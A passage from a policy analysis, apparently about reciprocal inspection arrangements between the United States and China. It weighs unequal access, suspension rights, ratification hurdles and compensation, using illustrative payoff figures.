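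Sending neutral inspectors only to B could help much more. If a quarter of what they saw eventually reached A, B's loss would fall from 4.8 to 1.2, and A would still benefit as long as its assurance stayed above 2. But A would have to admit B's officials while keeping its own at home. Sending neutral inspectors to both sides would be easier to defend, though B would then get less assurance too.

Of these remedies, only a right to suspend lets a government respond to a change such as the cryptographic discovery. Like a postponement after a suspected leak, a suspension should last no more than about 60 days unless both sides agree to new terms. The suspending government should have to give one of a few agreed reasons, and its rival could suspend visits for the same period.

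For the United States and China, a small and equal number of narrow checks, carried out at the same time, looks like the best first stage. Neither government would have to prove which of them was better at using the findings to steal from the other. They could consider unequal terms later if one showed from its own repair records that it needed more protection.

### Getting unequal terms approved

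Unequal terms would be hard to get approved in either country. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, where opponents would ask why Chinese officials could run twice as many checks in America as Americans could in China. If the terms favoured the United States, Chinese critics would probably compare them to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. The favoured side would also have to explain why it needed protection, which could give thieves useful information.

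An agreement short of a formal treaty would not need a ratification vote, but it would still face opposition. The Trilateral Agreement was only a joint statement, yet the vice-president still had to intervene to get Russian inspectors into Pfizer.

One answer is to write the same rules for both sides but let their effects differ. For example, developers on both sides could have up to 40 days to make repairs before a rival receives the findings. The findings would stay secret only as long as the repairs took, so a developer that needed all 40 days would keep them from its rival longer than one that finished in 10.

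Another option is to give both sides half access and compensate B outside the inspection. In the example, half access alone leaves A with a gain of 1.2 and B with a loss of 0.2. If A gave B something worth 0.5 to each of them, A would keep a gain of 0.7 and B would gain 0.3. The compensation might be technical help with general security standards, which could also shorten B's repair times. Governments have ratified openly unequal bargains before. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members accept inspections of all their nuclear material, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power, while five are allowed nuclear weapons. But China has far more bargaining power than most of the states that accepted those terms, so an agreement with equal visits and separate compensation would probably have a better chance than an openly unequal one.
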